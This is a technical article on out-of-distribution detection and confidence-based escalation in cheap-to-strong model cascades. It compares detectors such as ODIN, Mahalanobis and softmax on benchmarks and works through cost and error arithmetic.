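1. The network processes the image, and the detector divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, up to 1,000, before it applies softmax.
2. The detector computes how the highest probability, $S_{\hat y}$, would change with each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:
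$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\right)$$
3. The network processes the altered image, and the highest probability at temperature $T$ becomes the score.

Liang and colleagues found that the shift tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. The temperature matters because, when $T$ is large, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and the highest probability among $N$ classes is approximately

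$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score then ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average, whereas ordinary softmax depends mostly on the runner-up. For example, take ten classes and an image with logits of 8 for "truck", 7 for "car" and 0 for the rest. Its softmax score is 0.730. A vaguer image with a 4 for "truck" and 0 for everything else scores 0.858. At a high temperature the order reverses, since the first image's top logit is 6.5 above the average and the second's is only 3.6 above.

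### What a cheap model can afford

The softmax and energy scores need only the logits and add almost no computation. ODIN needs gradients, which providers of hosted language models almost never supply. It also adds a backward pass and a second forward pass, which roughly triples the computation. Suppose the stronger model uses ten times as much computation per query as the cheap one and receives 5% of queries. On average, a cascade then uses 1.5 times as much computation per query as the cheap model alone if it relies on the softmax score, and about 3.5 times as much if it relies on ODIN.

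The Mahalanobis score requires storing the average features of each class and one covariance matrix. For ResNet-50, a common image network with 25.6 million parameters and 2,048 features before its last layer, these come to about 6 million numbers for ImageNet's thousand classes. That is manageable, and the extra arithmetic is small. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, needs much more storage. Storing the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take about 2.5 billion numbers, nearly a hundred times the network's parameter count.

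Zhang and colleagues, who maintain the OpenOOD benchmark, timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images. The softmax score, the highest logit and ReAct (a method that clips unusually large activations) added little running time. Several others could increase it by orders of magnitude, including nearest neighbours and ASH, which removes part of the activations and rescales the rest. They say that very few papers in the field consider how much computation detectors need.

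### Early gains and later benchmarks

In an early test, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and used cropped images from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar set. ODIN cut FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, to 4.3%, from 34.7% with the softmax score. The proportional reduction was smaller, from 82.2% to 44.3%, when they trained the network on CIFAR-100 and resized the Tiny ImageNet images instead of cropping them.

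The test favoured ODIN in two ways. Liang and colleagues chose its temperature and pixel shift separately for each unfamiliar dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference, but an operator who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive has no such images. Some of the test sets were also too easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, from their benchmark because obvious artefacts in the images make detection trivial.

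Even the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), had a flaw of this kind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unfamiliar classes it offered for training also appeared in its tests. Version 1.5 removes this overlap and tunes each detector on unfamiliar classes that aren't in the test. The table shows some of its AUROC figures for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

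| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (2016) | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN (2017) | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis (2018) | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Energy (2020) | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (2021) | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ReAct (2021) | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
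| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH (2023) | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ODIN did worse than the softmax score on near OOD in both settings, and also on far OOD for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, far-OOD detection improved from 0.852 to 0.957. The best near-OOD detector in the table, ASH, beat the softmax score by only about two points there, and it came last on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near OOD has lagged partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far OOD. The largest near-OOD gain they found came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains on altered copies of each image. That combination reached 0.822.

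In most of these tests, the familiar images are clean. When Zhang and colleagues also counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes as familiar, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet fell by more than ten points, with the softmax score dropping from 0.760 to 0.608. Detectors therefore tend to mistake a blurry photo of a dog for an animal the network has no label for. This matters less in a cascade, which passes flagged inputs to a stronger model, than in a system that rejects them, because the stronger model may well classify the blurry photo more accurately.

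### Newer detectors and harder tests

Later work confirms that no detector is best everywhere, and partly explains why. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight unfamiliar datasets. The kind of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Detectors that reshape activations, such as ReAct and SCALE, worked best on an ordinarily trained network, because they exploit activation patterns that ordinary training produces and modern training methods change. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports the same inconsistency across datasets and models for detectors that edit activations.

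SCALE had the best average rank in Krumpl and colleagues' study, and the softmax score ranked low. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics of the activations at many layers with those of the training data, came second. But GRAM reached an AUROC of only 0.617 on near OOD in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test. Krumpl and colleagues also tested on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images, which probably accounts for some of the difference. A detector that ranks well on unfamiliar inputs can still be a poor choice for a cascade. GRAM separated the network's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, while the softmax score reached 0.848.

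Small changes in the setup can also reverse which detector does better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) compares detection scores on a network that learns bird species in successive batches. With five batches, the energy score accepted 59.7% of unfamiliar images as familiar, and the softmax score accepted 66.2%. With twenty batches, the energy score accepted 76.9% and the softmax score 67.9%.

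Outside image classification, detectors can do little better than chance. *MOOD* (2026) tested them in 264 settings on models that predict material properties. The median AUROC of every unsupervised detector was within 0.01 of chance (0.5). The strongest averaged 0.531, and supervised probes reached only 0.543.

The hardest recent image test was drawn from ImageNet. Other researchers had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of its thousand classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) checked these using human annotators, image searches and descriptions from an AI model, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside those classes. One image shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but ImageNet labels it as an electric ray.

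They then ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier, and picked the best detector for each unfamiliar dataset. Even with this favourable selection, the best detector accepted as familiar 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO (a carefully cleaned near-OOD set) and 65.0% of the 655 new images. The new images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't use differences in style to tell them apart. Human labellers had also mistaken the new images for a known class, so the 65.0% figure is close to a worst case and not typical of unfamiliar photographs.

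### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas will not solve the problem, because the scores don't measure what an OOD detector should estimate, which is whether an input came from a different distribution. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known label to give, and feature-based scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Both can be high for unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they are.

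Their small experiments show this. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.537). In another test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with confidence so similar to its confidence on real trucks that no threshold could have separated the two.

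The same thing happens at ImageNet scale. Li and colleagues tested four logit-based scores on three unfamiliar datasets, using 14 networks that included ResNets and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average, and the other three scores (highest logit, entropy and energy) each accepted over 60%. On one dataset, which contains pictures of striped textures, all four scores did about as badly as chance.

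Detectors can also misclassify familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the thousand classes, such as a truck with a cat on its bonnet, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any single label. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues ran one test on language, with BART, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on familiar data was 0.963. On SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, 95% or more of the examples were classified as familiar by the scores. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's text gives a figure above 92%, but its results table gives 83% to 88%. The SNLI figure is less bad for a cascade than it sounds, because the dataset poses the same task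 with the same three labels. BART may answer many of those examples correctly, and escalating them would be a waste.

### Missing information or unused information

Li and colleagues measured how much of a detector's error occurs because the features lack the information needed to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and how much occurs because the detector fails to use information the features contain. To do this, they relied on information a detector would not have in practice.

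1. They took the features of familiar and unfamiliar images from a network trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to tell the two groups apart. A real detector could not do this, since nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance.
2. They measured the oracle's AUROC on images it had not trained on. They attribute the shortfall from a perfect 1 to indistinguishable features, and count it as error that no feature-based detector can remove.
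3. They used both groups of images to find the directions in which the features vary most, kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that worked best, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score on those alone. They attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant features.

Across four networks, keeping only the relevant directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all the error that was not due to indistinguishable features. But the useful directions depended on the unfamiliar dataset. The 32 that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the thousand training classes, made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants. An operator who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like therefore cannot choose the right directions.

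The oracle's error may not be irreducible, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary between the two groups. A detector with a curved boundary, such as the Mahalanobis score, could in principle separate inputs that the oracle can't. The oracle's error is therefore better treated as an estimate of the limit than as proof of one. The dogs whose features overlap with those of the cats are stronger evidence that some information is missing altogether.

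Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model computes and what a detector can use in vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. They added a list of other names and scored each image by how much of its total similarity fell on the thousand ImageNet names. Without extra names, the best scores accepted 77.8% of the 655 images as familiar, averaged over eight models. The average fell to 58.6% with names of near neighbours of each class, generated by a GPT model, and to 13.8% with the true names of the unfamiliar objects. The models could recognise most of the objects when given their names, but the detector's performance depended on which names were on the list.

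### Remedies that leave the mismatch in place

Combining scores helps only sometimes. Li and colleagues found that the sum of the normalised softmax and Mahalanobis scores did better than either alone for some networks on textures, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or photographs from nature. They also criticise two ways of training on unfamiliar examples, outlier exposure and an added "unseen" class, which work mainly when those examples resemble the inputs the model later receives.

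Another remedy is to train several networks, or to keep a probability distribution over one network's weights, and measure how much the resulting predictions disagree. This disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty, and it reflects what can't be determined from the training data. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with three classes, a detector of this kind got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew, and its performance approached that of a single network.

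The objection holds if more data determine every weight. But familiar inputs can't determine a weight that none of them use, no matter how many there are, so disagreement between networks over that weight could still reveal an unfamiliar input. In practice, a simpler obstacle for a cheap model is that running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one.

### Why a model of the training data is not enough

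If classifiers measure the wrong thing, estimating the input's probability density $p(x)$, as Nguyen and colleagues suggested, may not solve the problem. A 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, showed that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

Li and colleagues argue that this is more than a defect of particular models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar is tied to a ratio:

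$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

The best way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to rank them by the ratio of their density under the unfamiliar data to their density under the familiar data, and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose, for example, that inputs are single numbers, with familiar ones following a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same density to $-2$ and $2$, although 2 is far more likely to come from the unfamiliar group. Ranking inputs by this density gives an AUROC of 0.855. If the model's centre is wrongly placed far to the left, the model treats larger numbers as less likely and the AUROC rises to 0.921, so the less accurate model is the better detector here.

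Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis score in effect models the density of the features as one bell-shaped cluster per class. When they replaced its covariance matrix step by step with an identity matrix, each step made the model fit ImageNet features worse but detect ImageNet-OOD better. A diffusion model (the kind behind most image generators) trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting photographs from nature but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct texture images accurately from noisy versions, although it had not been trained on any.

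Density also depends on how finely a model divides the data. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with breeds equally common within each species. Each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breeds would assign any dog a hundredth of the density it assigns any cat. That ranking doesn't help an operator who wants to detect other animals.

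A common fix is to test whether an input is typical of the data instead of whether its density is high. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, nearly all samples lie at about the same distance from the centre, so the exact centre is atypical even though it has the highest density. But the same point looks typical if judged by the average of its coordinates, so someone has to choose which property to test.

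Meinke and Hein's formula avoids part of this problem by using its density for other images to estimate the missing numerator. The estimate is only as good as the collection of images it is based on. Meinke and Hein's results near the training data are modest, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' argument.

### What the size of the model changes

The detector in a cascade usually works with the cheap model's own logits or features, so results for the largest networks flatter it. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors for each of eight networks on their 655 images. For four of them, the share accepted as familiar was:

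| Network | Parameters | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.9 million | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 68.7% |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | 64.4% |

The largest network has about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest and still accepts nearly two thirds of the images. Most of the improvement comes in the first step, which changes the training data as well as the size. The ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while ViT-B/16 first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. The next step, to a network more than twelve times larger, improves the result by 0.3 points, well within the sampling error of a test with 655 images.

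Li and colleagues found a larger effect on ImageNet-OOD. The softmax score accepted 83.2% of the unfamiliar images with ResNet-18, their smallest network, and 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, their largest, trained on 142 million images. Progress on the oracle test was also slow. Even with the largest network's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect.

Broader training can make a small model better at detecting unfamiliar images without making it bigger. Zhang and colleagues compared networks of identical size on ImageNet and found that one built on DINOv2 features detected unfamiliar images better than an ordinarily trained one in every test. Meta distilled that smaller DINOv2 model from its largest, which allows a rare direct comparison of student and teacher. Li and colleagues tested both on unfamiliar texture images, and the softmax score wrongly accepted 53.5%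 of them with the student and 48.0% with the teacher, so the student kept most of the teacher's ability. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one kind of unfamiliar image.

Some of the apparent benefit of broad training comes from making the test images less unfamiliar. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues found that detection was much better in networks trained on that collection, while accuracy on familiar images barely changed. A cheap model gains in the same way only if its training covered the kinds of inputs its users will send.

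A network's accuracy does not reliably predict how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Across the 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues compared, detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The training methods that raised accuracy most also compressed the features and narrowed the range of the top logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped more. Distillation was not among the families of training methods they compared.

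### What this means for 100,000 queries

Suppose a cheap model receives 100,000 queries, 1% of them unfamiliar. That share is realistic even for curated data, since Rozumnyi and colleagues' 655 images make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. The operator sets the detector's threshold on familiar data so that the cheap model keeps 95% of it. The detector also accepts 60% of unfamiliar inputs, slightly below the average rates that Li and colleagues report for logit-based scores.

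| | Escalated | Kept by the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 familiar queries | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar queries | 400 | 600 |

The detector does much better than chance, because escalating 5,350 queries at random would catch only about 54 unfamiliar ones. But it sends the stronger model more than 13 queries for every unfamiliar one it catches. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per query, the cascade costs 153,500 units, compared with 1,000,000 for the stronger model alone, and 49,500 of those units are for familiar queries. Some of that spending is useful, since with a softmax score the escalated familiar queries include many that the cheap model would have got wrong.

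The 600 unfamiliar queries that stay with the cheap model are the larger concern. If the model has no correct label for any of them, all its answers are wrong and none looks doubtful. At the acceptance rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues found for ResNet-50, 802 would stay, compared with 12 at the rate for a much larger network on plant photographs.

The escalation rate is also a poor indicator that unfamiliar queries have become more common. If they rise from 1% to 10% of the total and the detector performs as before, the cheap model answers 6,000 of them instead of 600, but the escalation rate rises only from 5.35% to 8.5%.

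## When inputs change, does the cheap model escalate the ones it gets wrong?

A detector estimates whether an input is unfamiliar, but the decision to escalate should depend on whether the cheap model will get the input wrong and whether the stronger model would do any better. The driving system may recognise a car at night but miss one in daylight because a hedge hides half of it. In tests on image classifiers, the plain softmax score catches errors about as well as the scores proposed to replace it, but it becomes less reliable on noisy or blurred images. In one test of a whole cascade on gradually degrading images, the cheap model escalated less often even as the cascade's accuracy fell.

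### A perfect novelty detector

Suppose a cheap model receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and the stronger model is right whenever the cheap model is right, and also on some inputs the cheap model gets wrong.

| | Cheap model right | Cheap model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar inputs | 855 | 45 (stronger model right on 30) |
| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 60 | 40 (stronger model right on 20) |

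A perfect novelty detector would escalate every input in the bottom row and nothing else. For comparison, a second hypothetical rule would escalate exactly the cheap model's errors, and a third would escalate only the errors the stronger model would fix.

| Escalation rule | Inputs escalated | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | 91.5% |
| Escalate unfamiliar inputs | 100 | 20 | 93.5% |
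| Escalate the cheap model's errors | 85 | 50 | 96.5% |
| Escalate only errors the stronger model fixes | 50 | 50 | 96.5% |

The novelty detector has an AUROC of 1 for spotting unfamiliar inputs, but using it to escalate 100 inputs corrects only 20 of the 50 fixable errors, because 60 of those inputs are ones the cheap model handles well. That is still far more than the five errors that 100 random escalations would correct on average. Using the error detector corrects all 50, but it also wastes 35 calls on inputs that both models get wrong.

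### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how far apart the two tasks are on real images. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer, and they call any other input out-of-model-scope. Each model has its own scope, whereas an input's status as OOD depends only on the training data. A student and a teacher that trained on the same images share a training distribution but have different scopes, and a cascade is worth running only because of that difference.

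In their simplest example, brightening CIFAR-10 test images in three steps lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 0.937 to 0.804, then 0.552, then 0.379. Nothing in the images shows at which step they become out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector that flagged every image would escalate about four right answers for each wrong one at the first step, and about three right answers for every five wrong ones at the last.

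They then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used three datasets as the familiar data (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN's house numbers) and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images. With two networks, that made 54 combinations. They could easily simulate a perfect detector because they knew which set each image came from.

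Every image the detector flagged from a new class was an error, because the network had no correct label to give. But in more than half of these combinations, the detector missed over 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or adversarial, and it also rejected many images the network classified correctly.

The 7% would be much higher in a cascade that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of 100,000 queries come from new classes and the cheap model errs on 5% of the rest, it makes 4,950 errors on familiar queries and 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would then miss 83% of the errors. Many of the errors on familiar queries would have low softmax confidence, so it makes more sense to add a novelty detector to the confidence threshold than to replace the threshold with one.

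Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors on both tasks, and the rankings differed. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags whatever falls outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but the test on unfamiliar images did not show this advantage.

The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a detector that learns from all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. The researchers' analysis led them to remove such images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box. This raised the share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77 on average, while the share of its alarms that were real errors stayed at about 0.68.

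Later work on monitoring also distinguishes between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set detector thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the inputs are OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model errors. Krumpl and colleagues likewise found that GRAM detected unfamiliar images well but not errors.

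### Which scores catch errors

If the goal is to catch errors, scores from different research fields should be compared on that task. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares them on clean images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all confidence thresholds, so lower is better. In a simplified example, four answers are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong and right. Keeping the top one, two, three or all four gives error rates of 0, 0, 33% and 25%, an average of 14.6%. If the wrong answer had the lowest confidence, the average would be 6.3%. AURC also falls when the model makes fewer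 errors, which AUROC for spotting errors does not measure.

The table shows AURC as a percentage for a vision transformer that Jaeger and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. For the new varieties, they trained it on broad categories and held back one type of object from each.

| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
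| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New varieties of known categories | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes: Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| New classes: house numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis score wins on two of the three new-class sets and loses everywhere else, by more than a factor of two on new varieties. The new-class rows exclude familiar images that the network got wrong, so they measure only how well the score separates correctly classified familiar images from new classes. Over the whole study, no method from the literature beat a softmax baseline across the range of changes. Scores built for OOD detection did best mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training data.

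One of those baselines, Monte Carlo dropout, averages the softmax output over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. It lowered AURC from 28.9% to 26.9% with a convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-100, but nearly doubled it, from 1.0% to 1.8%, with the transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10. Running the cheap model 50 times per input also removes its compute advantage.

The comparison also showed that rounding can cause missed escalations. When the top logit is far above the others, the computer rounds the softmax probability to exactly 1, so all such answers tie. With the transformer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for spotting errors was 0.949 at 64-bit precision, 0.859 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.693 at 16-bit, though the network's answers were the same each time. Cheap models often run at low precision to save money, so this could easily affect a cascade.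 Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision, or applying temperature scaling first, largely avoids the problem.

The larger network, a transformer, had a lower AURC than the convolutional networks on most datasets. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to its higher accuracy, since both kinds of network ranked their errors about equally well. An operator can therefore reduce missed escalations by choosing a more accurate cheap model, even if its confidence is no better at identifying errors.

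*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) has since argued that the measure, AURC, fails requirements that a full evaluation should meet, and proposes a replacement called AUGRC. This casts doubt on close results such as 45.6 against 47.0, but a gap as wide as 7.0 against 15.8 is less likely to depend on the choice of measure.

### The optimal escalation rule

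Detecting the cheap model's errors still doesn't take the stronger model into account. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the rule a cascade should follow when each model's chance of being right is known.

1. Let $\eta_1(x)$ be the probability that the cheap model's answer to input $x$ is correct, and $\eta_2(x)$ the same for the stronger model.
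2. Let $c$ be the cost of calling the stronger model, measured in errors. If $c = 0.01$, the operator would pay for up to 100 calls to avoid one error.
3. Keeping the input costs $1 - \eta_1(x)$ on average, and escalating it costs $1 - \eta_2(x) + c$.
4. Escalating is cheaper when
$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

For example, let $c$ be 0.1 and take three inputs.

| Input | Cheap model's chance | Stronger model's chance | Gain from escalating |
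|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The optimal rule escalates A and C. Even if the cheap model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, a threshold on it escalates B before either A or C, which wastes the call.

The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the gain from escalating and $c$. If the cheap model is certain to be wrong and the stronger model certain to be right, a missed escalation loses $1 - c$. If both models are equally good, an unnecessary call loses $c$. With $c = 0.05$, the missed escalation loses 19 times as much.

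Confidence alone is enough when it ranks inputs in the same order as the gain from escalating them. This happens, for instance, when the stronger model has the same chance of being right on every input, because the gain then depends only on the cheap model. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence worked very well in ordinary classification tasks where the stronger model's probabilities were accurate, but identified three situations where it falls short.

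In the first, a small network trained on all of ImageNet escalates to a larger dog specialist, trained on all the dog pictures but only 4% or 2% of the others. A confidence threshold kept sending the specialist pictures of other things. A rule that compared both models' confidence escalated mainly dogs and was more accurate, but it had to run the specialist on every input, which defeats the purpose of a cascade.

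The second is label noise. When the training labels of some classes are random, neither model can learn those classes. The cheap model is unsure about them and escalates, but the stronger model does no better than chance.

The third is a shift between training and test data, a milder version of the missing threes. The researchers trained both models on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 500 images each and the rest only 50, then tested them on all classes equally. The larger network did better on the rare classes, so those were the inputs worth escalating.

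Their remedy is a tiny network that takes the cheap model's class probabilities and predicts the gain from escalating. It learns from a separate labelled set, where an input counts as $+1$ if only the stronger model is right, $-1$ if only the cheap model is right, and 0 otherwise. In all three situations, the learned rule was more accurate than the confidence threshold at many escalation rates. On the long-tailed data, the best version escalated images from the rare classes.

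The learned rule overfitted in one test with the dog specialist, although its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. It also uses only the cheap model's output, so if a motorcycle and a truck produce the same class probabilities, the rule makes the same escalation decision for both. Jitkrittum and colleagues did not test out-of-distribution inputs and leave them to future work.

### Errors that both models share

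Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a formula that shows how the two models' errors combine. With $r$ the escalation rate, $D = 1$ when the cheap model escalates, and $E = 1$ when a model is wrong:

$$e_{\text{cascade}} = (1-r)\,e_{\text{cheap}} + r\,e_{\text{strong}} + \text{Cov}(D, E_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Cov}(D, E_{\text{cheap}})$$

The first two terms give the error rate if the cascade escalated at random. The third term adds error when escalations fall on inputs that the stronger model gets wrong, and the last term removes error when they fall on inputs that the cheap model gets wrong. For the perfect novelty detector in the example above, $r$ is 0.1, and the error rates are 8.5% for the cheap model and 3.5% for the stronger one. Random escalation would give an error rate of 8.0%. The covariance with the stronger model's errors adds 1.65 percentage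 points and the covariance with the cheap model's errors removes 3.15, which gives 6.5%.

Zellinger and Thomson say that the covariance with the stronger model's errors is usually much smaller than the other one, so an operator can judge a cascade mostly by how well the cheap model spots its own errors. On hard maths questions, for example, the language model Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B but made a better first stage, because it judged its own answers better. (It also graded every model's answers in that experiment, which may have helped it slightly.)

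That simplification is less safe when inputs change, because noise that confuses the cheap model may also confuse the stronger one. The cheap model would then escalate exactly the inputs that the stronger model gets wrong.

### Confidence on corrupted images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly corrupted inputs. Calibration got worse as the corruption grew stronger, and recalibrating on clean data did not prevent this. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues still described the study as one of the few exceptions in a field that mostly tested confidence on clean data.

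Corruption can harm a cascade by moving scores past a fixed threshold, or by making right answers less likely to score above wrong ones. Suppose a cheap model gives its right answers a score of 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.5 on clean images, and the cascade escalates anything below 0.7. On blurred images, the scores rise to 0.95 and 0.75. Right answers still score higher, but the cascade no longer escalates the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would fix this. If blur instead gave right and wrong answers the same spread of scores, no threshold would separate them.

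In a small test, Jaeger and colleagues used clean CIFAR-100 images to set a fixed threshold on a learned confidence score called ConfidNet, so that at most 15% of accepted answers should be wrong. The error rate among accepted answers stayed within that limit on new clean images but exceeded it on corrupted ones, by more as the corruption became more severe.

More natural changes also raise the error rate among accepted answers. In the same study, a ResNet-50 was trained to classify tissue images from a group of hospitals. With the softmax score, its AURC was 1.0% on new images from those hospitals and 14.3% on images from other hospitals. On a set of ImageNet categories, AURC rose from 0.8% to 17.5% when the test contained new varieties of each category. AURC can rise because accuracy falls or because the score gets worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Either change leaves more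 wrong answers with the cheap model at a given escalation rate.

### A cascade on noisy and degrading images

Unlike those tests, the one in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) included a stronger model to receive the escalated inputs. The cheap model was a small convolutional network and the stronger one a ResNet-18, both trained on clean CIFAR images. The researchers then fine-tuned the cheap model with Gatekeeper, a training loss that lowers its confidence on answers it gets wrong. The cheap model escalated whenever its highest softmax probability was below a fixed threshold of 0.7.

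On clean CIFAR-10 images, the small network alone was 75.2% accurate, the ResNet-18 was 94.1% accurate, and the cascade was 92.2% accurate. The cascade escalated about half of the images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 35.7% for the small network, 77.1% for the ResNet-18 and 74.4% for the cascade, which escalated 79% of the images.

To measure the quality of escalation separately from the threshold, the researchers varied the share of escalated images, $r$, and compared the cascade's accuracy with that of random escalation and of ideal escalation:

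$$s_d = \frac{A_{\text{cascade}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Here each $A$ is the accuracy under that way of choosing images, averaged over all values of $r$ from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the cheap model escalates the most useful images first, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

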